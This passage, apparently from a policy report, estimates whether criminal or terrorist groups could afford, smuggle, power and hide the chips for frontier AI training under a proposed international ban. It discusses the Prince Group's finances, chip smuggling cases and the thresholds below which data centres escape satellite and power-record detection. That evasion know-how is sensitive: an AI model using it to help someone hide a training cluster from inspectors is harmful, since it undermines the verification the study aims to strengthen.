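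Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. That didn't stop the American forfeiture case, because such a case is against the property, not the person (Cioffi, 2026, *Byteing Back*). In March, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the government had failed to connect the coins with any crime. Dozens of other parties also claim the coins. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* mentions claims in the court filings that Chinese investors backed a mine in Iran. Some of the fortune may therefore have belonged to other people, though this is one outlet's account of untested claims. In late June, the government was still asking the judge to make Chen and the Prince Group answer written questions (MLex, 2026).

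The fortune has shrunk with the price of bitcoin, falling to $9 billion by March 2026. In late November, CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026) showed a bitcoin price of $61,753, which made the coins worth about $7.9 billion.

Governments also acted against the rest of the business. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and the U.S. Treasury named 146 targets within the group. The Treasury also cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company that had laundered at least $4 billion for various criminals since 2021, from the American financial system. In June 2026 it added 35 more targets, according to *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* (2026). By then, other countries had seized or frozen assets worth billions of dollars.

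Investigators may not have found all of the group's money. COIN360 reported that a wallet linked to Lubian moved 11,886 bitcoin, worth about $1.3 billion, soon after the case became public. If the group still controlled that wallet, it had kept more money than the largest known final training run cost.

### Why revenue is not a budget

A group has to cover the costs of its crimes before it can spend the proceeds on anything else. A scam network needs buildings, guards, recruiters and phones, and a drug network has to buy and ship its product. Both also pay for protection. Chen kept a ledger that recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in repayments to associates for bribes and luxury purchases, including a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior foreign official. Prosecutors say some of the bribes bought warnings of police raids.

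The remaining money is divided among many people. The total for "the cartels" is spread across many groups, each of which takes a share along the smuggling route. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Major Ecuador-Based Cocaine Network Linked to Violent Gangs* (2026) describes one network, with ties to Ecuadorian gangs, that shipped thousands of kilograms of cocaine a month to Mexico. Ransomware gangs commonly lease their software to partners who carry out the attacks and keep most of the ransom. Even the Prince Group had outside investors in at least one compound, according to the U.S. Treasury. Terrorist groups divide their funds too. The Islamic State relies on people who move money among its regional branches, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets ISIS Facilitators and Disrupts Terrorist Financial Networks* (2026).

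Criminal groups then have to launder their money, which is slow and costs a commission. The Prince Group used professional launderers, online casinos and dozens of shell companies. Its casino payroll ledgers included a reminder to pay wages with "clean money", so even ordinary staff costs depended on laundering. One shell company told its American bank to expect about $2 million a month in deposits, then received $28 million in one month. At that rate, one account could have handled over $300 million a year. The bank later closed and reached settlements with regulators over alleged failures to monitor its customers.

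Criminal groups also lose money to thieves and governments. Cryptocurrency lets them hold billions of dollars without a bank, but someone else can take all of it at once. Besides the Lubian theft, a Prince Group finance employee allegedly stole some of the profits in 2024. In a separate case, London police seized 61,000 bitcoin from Zhimin Qian, who had defrauded thousands of people in China. The coins were worth about £3.8 billion in October 2026, according to Newsbeast's *Ποιος θα κρατήσει την περιουσία*.

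The last obstacle is finding sellers who will take the money. The Prince Group's leaders used dirty money to buy private jets and a Picasso from a New York auction house, but a painting takes one payment to one of many possible sellers. A large training project needs repeated payments to a power company and a few chip suppliers, all of which would want to know who the customer was and what the equipment was for. Front companies can get around such questions for a while, as the Texas mine suggests. But once a government imposes sanctions on the owner, any supplier that deals with the group risks penalties.

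### A worked budget

The table below applies these deductions to the Prince Group. The favourable case treats the associate's boast as accurate. The cautious case starts from $3 billion. That figure and all the percentages are assumptions.

| Step | Favourable case | Left | Cautious case | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | The boast | $11 billion | Assumed | $3 billion |
| Running costs and bribes | 50% | $5.5 billion | 70% | $900 million |
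| Partners, investors and managers | 50% | $2.8 billion | 60% | $360 million |
| Laundering | 10% | $2.5 billion | 20% | $290 million |
| Theft, seizure and frozen accounts | 10% | $2.2 billion | 30% | $200 million |
| Share given to one project | 20% | $450 million | 10% | $20 million |

The result is $20 million to $450 million a year, and about $100 million seems a fair middle estimate. The payments to Warp Data are a rough check. They came to $60 million in five months, a rate of $144 million a year, and went to a business that could earn the money back.

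If a secret project split its budget between research and final runs as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, $100 million would leave $10 million to $23 million for the final run. At the rental prices used earlier, that would buy roughly 4×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. So on a typical yearly budget, one of Asia's richest alleged criminal organisations could exceed the ban's limit, but only to train a model in the same class as the free models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, or somewhat better.

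Savings could pay for much more. Chen had personally kept the keys to wallets holding 127,271 bitcoin, which he then lost to a hacker. Had he still controlled the coins in October 2025, they would have been worth enough, on paper, to pay for a whole frontier project at any of the costs estimated above. At the price of late November 2026, they would still have covered the lower estimates. Most of that value came from the rise in bitcoin's price after 2020, and to buy chips, he would have had to sell the coins through exchanges that could freeze them. Still, a criminal raising the money can't be ruled out, because at least one alleged criminal accumulated a fortune large enough to grow into that sum.

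### What state hackers can steal

North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. That theft brought in nearly twice as much as all the ransomware payments Chainalysis had counted for 2024. It would have paid for the largest known final training run, at least at rental prices for the computing hardware.

They took much more the following year. Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* (2026), which reprints a Justice Department statement, puts the amount stolen from the exchange Binance on about 29 October at over $6 billion. Within four weeks, American authorities had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of it. Over $1.1 billion of that was in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar and issued by a single American company.

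These thefts show that hacking can bring in enough money for frontier-scale training almost overnight, without years of building a criminal business, but also that such sums are hard to keep. North Korea's hackers have years of practice and a government that protects them, and they still lost nearly half of the Binance money within a month. A private gang that carried out the same theft would have no country to hide in, and it would have to buy hardware with what was left while several governments traced the coins. The Bybit theft is therefore better evidence about secret state projects than about criminal ones.

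### Would a criminal want to?

A group that wants profit would compare a training project with its other uses for the money. The project is worth paying for only if

*p* × *V* > *C* × (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *C* is the cost, *t* the number of years before the model is ready, *r* the yearly return on the group's existing crimes and *p* the chance that the project succeeds. *V* is the extra profit from owning the model, over and above what the group could earn with AI that it can rent or download.

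Suppose the project costs $300 million, takes three years and has a 20% chance of success, and that ordinary crime returns 50% a year. For simplicity, suppose the group pays the full cost at the start. *V* then has to exceed $5.1 billion. With a 50% chance of success and a 20% return on ordinary crime, *V* still has to exceed $1 billion. Nobody knows the true values, but long delays and poor odds mean that *V* has to be high, especially for a business that can reinvest its profits in another scam compound.

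*V* is probably small for most crimes. Pig-butchering scams depend on friendly, plausible messages in many languages, which existing models can already write. A secretly trained model would have to be much better at something profitable, such as finding software flaws that no other model could find. A group could also sell access to a model without safeguards, but it would have to compete with free models whose safeguards users can remove, and any customer might be an informer.

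Training would also attract more dangerous attention. The Prince Group allegedly protected itself by paying officials in the countries where it operated. Such payments work best for crimes that those governments can tolerate. A gang that broke a ban enforced by both the United States and China would give both governments a reason to look for it, even though it could mostly do without the model it was training.

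None of this would deter a group that wanted power or mass death more than profit. Such groups have existed, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made nerve gas in the 1990s. But most are too poor for frontier-scale training. If the Islamic State spent all the reserves shown in the first table on chip time, it could pay for a final run of about 4×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, again in the same class as the free models. It had much more money at its height, but it also had to fight a war and govern millions of people.

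A rich leader with such aims would be harder to rule out. Someone who cared more about the model than about profit could give it everything left after the other deductions, instead of a tenth or a fifth. In the favourable case that is $2.2 billion a year, enough for a $5 billion project in a little over two years. In the cautious case it is $200 million a year, and the same project would take 25 years. The leader would still have to keep paying partners and officials who cared only about money. But Chen's sole control of his wallets suggests that a leader may be able to spend cryptocurrency savings without anyone else's consent. No known crime boss has had both a fortune like Chen's and a wish to build dangerous AI, although too few criminals are that rich for this to prove much.

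## Getting and keeping the chips

To carry out the training, a group would have to buy or rent AI chips, keep them off the ban's chip registry and replace any that failed. Training on a few hundred chips for half a year could exceed the legal limit. Matching the largest known training run in the same time would take about 130,000 chips.

### How many chips a run takes

The number of chips depends on the size of the run and the time available:

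chips = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × seconds of training)

A 180-day run lasts about 15.6 million seconds. At the 25% utilisation used for the cost estimates, an H100 completes about 3.8×10^21 operations in that time, so 10^24 FLOP requires 260 chips. The table also covers a two-year run, which slower progress under a ban could make worthwhile.

| Final run (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | H100s for two years | Price of the 180-day set | Share of all AI chips sold by end of 2025 |
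|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 260 | 64 | $8 million | 0.001% |
| 10^25 | 2,600 | 640 | $81 million | 0.01% |
| 10^26 | 26,000 | 6,400 | $810 million | 0.1% |
| 5×10^26 | 130,000 | 32,000 | $4.1 billion | 0.7% |

The prices are calculated at about $31,000 a chip, based on Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025. Nvidia's newer B200 does a little over twice as much work as an H100, so fewer than 60,000 of them could complete the largest run in 180 days.

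These numbers cover only the final run. A group that owned its chips could run its experiments on them first. But if the final run used 10% to 23% of the project's computing, as it did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the chips would be busy for two to five years.

### Who has them now

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running, if buyers took three months to install them. The stock had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. A secret project would therefore need only a negligible share of the world's chips.

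Much of the stock has well-known owners. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five leading developers, which rent many of the chips they use:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
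| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Inspectors could easily find these companies. But the five probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips. A much larger number of cloud companies, smaller developers and other businesses owned or used the rest, and a group looking for chips would have a better chance of getting them from these businesses.

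### Why a group couldn't make its own

Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google and Amazon design some. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from one family of its production processes, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to Scher and colleagues. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Specialised plants then package the processor and memory together, and manufacturers build the finished chips into servers.

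China has spent years trying to replace the foreign parts of this chain. Yet of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Since a large state has found it this hard to build its own chain, no criminal group could do so in secret.

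The narrow supply chain makes monitoring easier, but chips can still reach unauthorized customers. By 2025, TSMC was under investigation over processors it had made for Huawei, a Chinese company under American restrictions. Chips can also be diverted after a legitimate buyer has taken delivery.

### What smuggling shows about scale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The illegal trade that followed is the best evidence of how many chips smugglers can move. CNAS estimates they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

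Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales to get about 700,000. The results are close, but both depend on guesses. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

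Many buyers split the 660,000 H100-equivalents, which together would be enough for five runs as large as the biggest in the first table. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A third arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s to a Chinese appliance maker for $120 million, or $50,000 each. That order was large enough that Nvidia required its own staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

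An order of 260 chips would therefore be ordinary in this market, and one of 2,600 would be large. At $50,000 each, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.3 billion, and the chips for the largest run would cost $6.5 billion. The alleged schemes that reached this scale involved a manufacturer's insiders or a whole cloud company. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that tens of thousands of the chips it imported were missing from its Malaysian data centres, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

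Money would be a serious limit at these prices. If the Prince Group spent all of its estimated $100 million a year on smuggled chips, it could buy 2,000 H100s but would have nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The chips would complete about 8×10^24 FLOP in 180 days, or 3×10^25 in two years. The two-year total is about a sixteenth of the largest known run.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought several cases since late 2025. Apart from the guilty pleas in the Hao Global case, these are allegations:

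- Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the funding came from China, and the authorities seized over $50 million in equipment and cash.
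- In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men over servers from Supermicro, a manufacturer that Fortune (2026) identifies and that prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing. A company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.
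- In another case that month, the Justice Department accused three people of trying to get servers to China by way of Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that they failed its checks on customers and received no chips from it.
- In October 2026, the FBI and other agencies brought a case against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of selling more than $300 million of servers to buyers in China, including the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

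Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

The Supermicro case is by far the largest. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. If all of them reached China, this one scheme moved enough hardware for the largest run in the table. One defendant co-founded the manufacturer and sat on its board. He has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

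At the other end of the scale, one of Lui's purchase orders was for 27 servers with H100s, priced at $7.6 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 216 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven months. Smugglers have apparently filled orders of this kind, and a single one could be enough to break the ban's training limit.

Prosecutors have said little about what first alerted them. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer audited the buyer's equipment in August 2025, and the Commerce Department also arranged an inspection. The department put shipments to the buyer on hold well before the charges became public. In Lui's case, prosecutors cite bank records and emails. In one email, an associate told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China.

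Nothing in these cases suggests that a criminal or terrorist group wanted the chips for itself. The smugglers broke the law to supply Chinese customers. Epoch AI lists a dozen cases of alleged smuggling and names no such group as a buyer.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because investigators don't always identify the final user and most smuggling may go undetected. Export controls also restrict chips mainly by country. American companies need no licence to ship this kind of hardware to Malaysia or Singapore, so a criminal group operating there might buy chips without appearing in a smuggling case. The record shows that a large black market exists and that nearly all the known smuggling serves Chinese demand, but it doesn't rule out that gangs have bought AI chips.

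### Would the same trade survive a ban?

A ban backed by both the United States and China would remove much of what makes chip smuggling easy today. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China, so vendors can advertise them openly. In a non-exhaustive search, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Under the ban, the Chinese police would have reason to investigate such listings.

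The United States has also spent little on enforcing its export controls. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices the controls, had about $55 million a year for enforcement. Governments that regarded secret training as a threat to human survival would presumably spend far more.

A group's speed would matter as much as its money. Epoch AI points out that catching a smuggler can reveal years of earlier deals, which makes it easier to detect shipments than to intercept them. Late detection does little for export controls, because the chips are already in China, but it could still stop a secret training project if the run had not finished. The authorities arrested Lui about two years after the alleged shipments. By then, a 180-day run would have been long over and a two-year run would have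 been nearly finished.

### Renting from a cloud company

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of their chips and rent the rest, so a secret developer might hope to do the same. For a large provider, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be a modest order, worth about $2.2 million. The largest runs would require far bigger orders. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent about 300,000 H100-equivalents in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Very few customers could place an order near that size, and a provider would know who they were.

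Identity checks are looser for ordinary orders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told American cloud companies to verify their customers and find out whether foreigners were using their chips to train AI, as Bernabei and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the export rules as of April 2026, Chinese customers could generally rent chips outside China if they kept to limits on how they used them and passed checks against sanctions lists. A sanctioned group such as the Prince Group would need someone else to rent on its behalf.

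A provider knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, even without reading the customer's data, so it can work out the largest run the customer could have done on them. Reaching the 10^24 FLOP limit takes at least 280,000 H100-hours in the 16-bit format, so a customer who has used fewer can't have passed it on that provider's machines. But the customer could have accounts with several providers.

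It is harder to tell what a large customer is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power consumption alone would distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to hide the training. Temporary access to the customer's code would make this easier. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. A provider could give 128 chips fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, so that the group could run a model but not join a large training run.

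The MIRI draft would prevent most secret training on rented chips within participating countries, because inspectors would check how customers used any registered cluster. A secret developer would need to deceive the inspectors, find a provider willing to break the law, or rent in a country outside the agreement.

### What the ban would change

After the initial count, the draft's registry would follow each chip in a declared cluster until inspectors had certified its destruction. Until then, a broken chip would count as a working one. The coalition would have to approve every transfer of AI chips in advance, and inspectors could watch the move. Monitoring would cover every stage from making the processor and memory to installing the finished chip, and any factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly production.

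Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running existing models, so their chips would still earn money. Owners would therefore have less reason to risk prison by selling them to criminals, although a failing company might take that risk. Some people expect a ban to leave huge numbers of idle chips for criminals to pick up, which would be more likely if the ban outlawed AI altogether.

Scher and colleagues would rather gather chips in a limited number of places than rely on remote checks, because today's chips have weak security. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure they stay there. For future chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a remote check in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted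 the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a secure version of such technology might take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit it to existing chips in one or two years, if the authorities already knew where those chips were. An owner who had hidden old chips could leave the feature off. Location checks would help keep registered chips from disappearing, but they wouldn't find chips that had disappeared before the count. CNAS (2023) notes that measures against smuggling chips to China can also help keep them from dangerous non-state groups.

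### The chips that escape the count

The count would miss some chips. If it missed 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would remain outside the registry, more than would be needed to complete the largest known training run in 180 days. If the ban came later, there would be more chips to count.

Such chips would help an outlaw group only if it could find their holders, buy the chips and bring them together. Most would probably belong to companies and governments that had hidden them for their own use. Others would be in the small sets the draft lets people keep. A group that bought only legal sets of up to 16 H100s would need at least 17 sets for a 180-day run of 10^24 FLOP, and more than 1,600 for one of 10^26. The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and spot people building up a cluster.

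The assembled cluster would also have to stay hidden. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily, and probably those of 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even if the group spread the largest run over two years, it would need 32,000 chips, and authorities could probably find a cluster of that size.

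For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the extra time would make more difference, reducing the cluster from 26,000 chips to 6,400. Scher and colleagues are less confident about clusters of that size. Runs of 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would be the hardest to prevent, because the group would need at most a few thousand chips and perhaps fewer than a hundred. Splitting the cluster among many sites would make each part harder to find but would slow the training.

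### Keeping the chips running

A group that had assembled its chips would then have to keep them working. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Each training step needs every chip to finish its share of the work, so one failure can stop the whole run. The developer then replaces or bypasses the faulty part and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. With automated tools and experienced engineers, Meta still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

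At Meta's rate, a run on 260 chips would be interrupted about 22 times in 180 days, or once every eight days. A run on 130,000 chips would be interrupted about 11,000 times, or once every 23 minutes. A longer run on fewer chips would have about as many interruptions, but more time between them. A small team could handle the interruptions on 260 chips by hand, but 130,000 chips would require software and staff comparable to Meta's.

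Many faults go away after a restart, so the number of interruptions overstates the number of chips lost. About half of Meta's interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory. If each of those had ruined a chip, Meta would have been losing 9% of its chips a year. On that pessimistic assumption, a 180-day run with 260 chips would need about a dozen spares, and one with 130,000 would need nearly 6,000, which would cost $180 million new or $290 million on the black market. At that rate, a hidden stock in constant use would shrink by half in about seven years.

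A lawful owner can ask the manufacturer to diagnose a fault or replace a chip under warranty, but a secret owner would have to avoid such requests because they could reveal a serial number or a location. The MIRI draft would also forbid anyone to salvage or resell parts from decommissioned chips without permission. A small project could store all the spares it needed before it began, but a large one would have to buy thousands of extra chips in advance or keep returning to the black market during the run. Each purchase would give investigators another chance to find the project.

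## Electricity, buildings and the risk of being found

A group that had obtained its chips would need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them continuously for months. A training run just above the ban's limit would draw about as much power as 300 American homes, which inspectors could easily miss. The largest known run would draw as much power as 155,000 homes. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so power is a barrier mainly because it is hard to get large amounts without anyone noticing.

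### How much power a run needs

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network. Other estimates are lower per chip. Scher and Thiergart give about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives about 10 MW for 10,000. These estimates put the total at 1,000 to 1,500 watts per chip. The table uses 1,300 watts, or 130 MW for 100,000 chips.

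| Final run (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | Power | Equivalent in US homes | Electricity bill | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 260 | 0.34 MW | 310 | $150,000 | $8 million |
| 10^25 | 2,600 | 3.4 MW | 3,100 | $1.5 million | $81 million |
| 10^26 | 26,000 | 34 MW | 31,000 | $15 million | $810 million |
| 5×10^26 | 130,000 | 170 MW | 155,000 | $73 million | $4.1 billion |

At the assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 2% as much as the chips. At three times that price it would still cost only about 5% as much, so a group that could afford the chips could also afford the electricity to run them.

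If spread over two years, the 10^26 FLOP run would need about 8 MW and the largest run about 42 MW, and the total bill for each would stay about the same.

An ordinary commercial building can draw a few hundred kilowatts, so the smallest run in the table needs no special arrangement with the power company. A site drawing 34 MW needs its own connection to the high-voltage network, which the grid operator has to plan and build. The operator will want to know what the power is for. Diesel generators would avoid the need for a grid connection, but a plant of that size would still attract attention because it would burn roughly 220,000 litres of fuel a day, or about seven road tankers.

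### What illegal bitcoin mines show

Illegal bitcoin mining gives some idea of whether people can run power-hungry computers in secret. In Malaysia, many miners steal power by bypassing the electricity meter. The deputy energy minister put the loss at about RM700 million a year (over $150 million), according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At an assumed tariff of RM0.45 per kilowatt-hour, that would buy a continuous supply of nearly 180 MW, slightly more than the largest known training run would need. The thefts have links to organised crime, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026).

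But the miners take this power at thousands of small sites. Between 2022 and May 2026, the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, according to figures given to parliament and reported in ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines a raid. If each machine draws around 3 kilowatts, a typical site uses about 75 kilowatts, which could run fewer than 60 H100s.

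Individual cases are on the same scale. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that police in Johor found 71 machines in three houses and a shop-house in July 2026. The gang had run them for about a month and employed a manager and two outside technicians. Police elsewhere seized 75 machines in one raid that month, according to Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026). Those 75 machines would draw about two-thirds of the power needed for a 180-day training run of 10^24 FLOP.

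In both cases the police worked with the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional. The deputy energy minister has asked the public to report suspicious electricity use and warned landlords that they may be held responsible for their tenants. These efforts find many sites but probably miss many more. The energy ministry has linked the losses to some 14,000 sites over five years. If the ministry's count and the count of raids cover the same kind of site, police raided only about one in five. They made 629 arrests, or about one for every five raids.

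The Malaysian evidence shows that a power company can help find sites far smaller than 1 MW, but only when those sites steal electricity. A training group that paid its bills would leave no missing electricity to look for. It would be an ordinary customer, although the power company would have a name and address on file.

Mining is also much easier to split up than training. A gang can spread its machines across several houses and lose almost nothing. It can switch them off at any time, and if the police raid one house, the machines in the others keep earning money. Training needs fast links between the chips and copes badly with interruptions, so losing one building could end the project. Thousands of small hidden mines are therefore poor evidence that a group could hide one large training site.

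The police would also look harder for illegal training than for illegal mining, which Malaysian police usually investigate under two charges that each carry at most five years in prison.

### How small a site inspectors can find

Most research on finding hidden data centres is about states hiding them from other states. A criminal group would find hiding one harder, because the government of the country it operates in would normally be searching too. That government can read the power company's records, fly over any building and send in the police. The size limits below come from the research on states, and some of them probably overstate how large a data centre criminals could hide.

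Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but may not reveal smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory. The larger sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site produces so much heat that it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

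The 10 MW figure depends on one test of a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are hopeful about infrared images because computing equipment gives off heat that is hard to mask, but they don't say how small a site infrared could reveal. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these show only the outside of a building.

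By this standard, satellites would reveal the two largest runs in the power table and miss the two smallest. A two-year run of 10^26 FLOP would fall just below the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out undeclared clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is trying to hide the site, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult.

Electricity records have about the same limit as satellite images. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, but so do many ordinary businesses. Scher and Thiergart think even the 6 MW used by a 5,000-chip site is probably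 too little to reveal it. Wasil and colleagues also warn that rough measurements of energy use may detect only large violations.

Purchase records can expose a project before it uses any power. Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs officers look for chip imports far beyond what a region's known data centres need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, also suggests questioning suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. Neither paper gives a minimum order size, but an order of 260 chips would hardly stand out in a market of millions.

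Public records reveal more about who owns the world's AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20 million to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is more than seven times the number of chips needed to complete the largest known training run in 180 days.

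Banks could flag large payments for AI hardware, as they already do for other suspicious transactions. Rahman considers purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars easy to detect when a private buyer makes them in a market economy. Purchases of that size would include the chips for training runs of 10^26 FLOP and above. The $8 million needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP might be harder to detect, since a Prince Group shell company allegedly took in $28 million in one month through an American bank.

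An inspector inside a building can recognise AI chips in any quantity, but someone must first decide which buildings to inspect. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. That number would achieve little across tens of thousands of possible sites unless inspectors had good leads. Police investigating a criminal group wouldn't need a treaty and could search as many places as they had grounds to.

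The leads are most likely to come from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work as three of six main layers of verification. They give satellite images, financial audits, supplier records and inspections only a supporting role, because each is limited in scope or a determined violator could get around it. An informant can report a site of any size, although smaller sites have fewer people who could talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards informants with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for reporting the bank Merrill Lynch.

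All the limits based on size will become less useful over time, because reaching a given level of ability will take less computing. Even at Rahman's slow rate of progress under a ban, 50% a year, a model that now takes 34 MW to train would take 10 MW in about three years. The largest known training run would take 10 MW in about seven years.

For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a ban. Tracking new chips from the factory also gets harder over time, but more slowly, and if it worked perfectly, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding data centres. They point out that AI uses less than a fifth of data centres' electricity, so most of the buildings inspectors visited would contain no AI chips.

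### Could a data centre hide under the sea?

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed, and their study is an example of how researchers assess a hidden site. They first asked whether anyone could build and run such a site, then how each kind of sensor might detect it.

Power and cooling would be manageable for a data centre on the seabed. Undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW required, and the sea would take away the heat. The main obstacle is maintenance. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years from 2018, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair them without bringing up the whole capsule, and a large training run needs engineers to replace parts and reconnect cables constantly.

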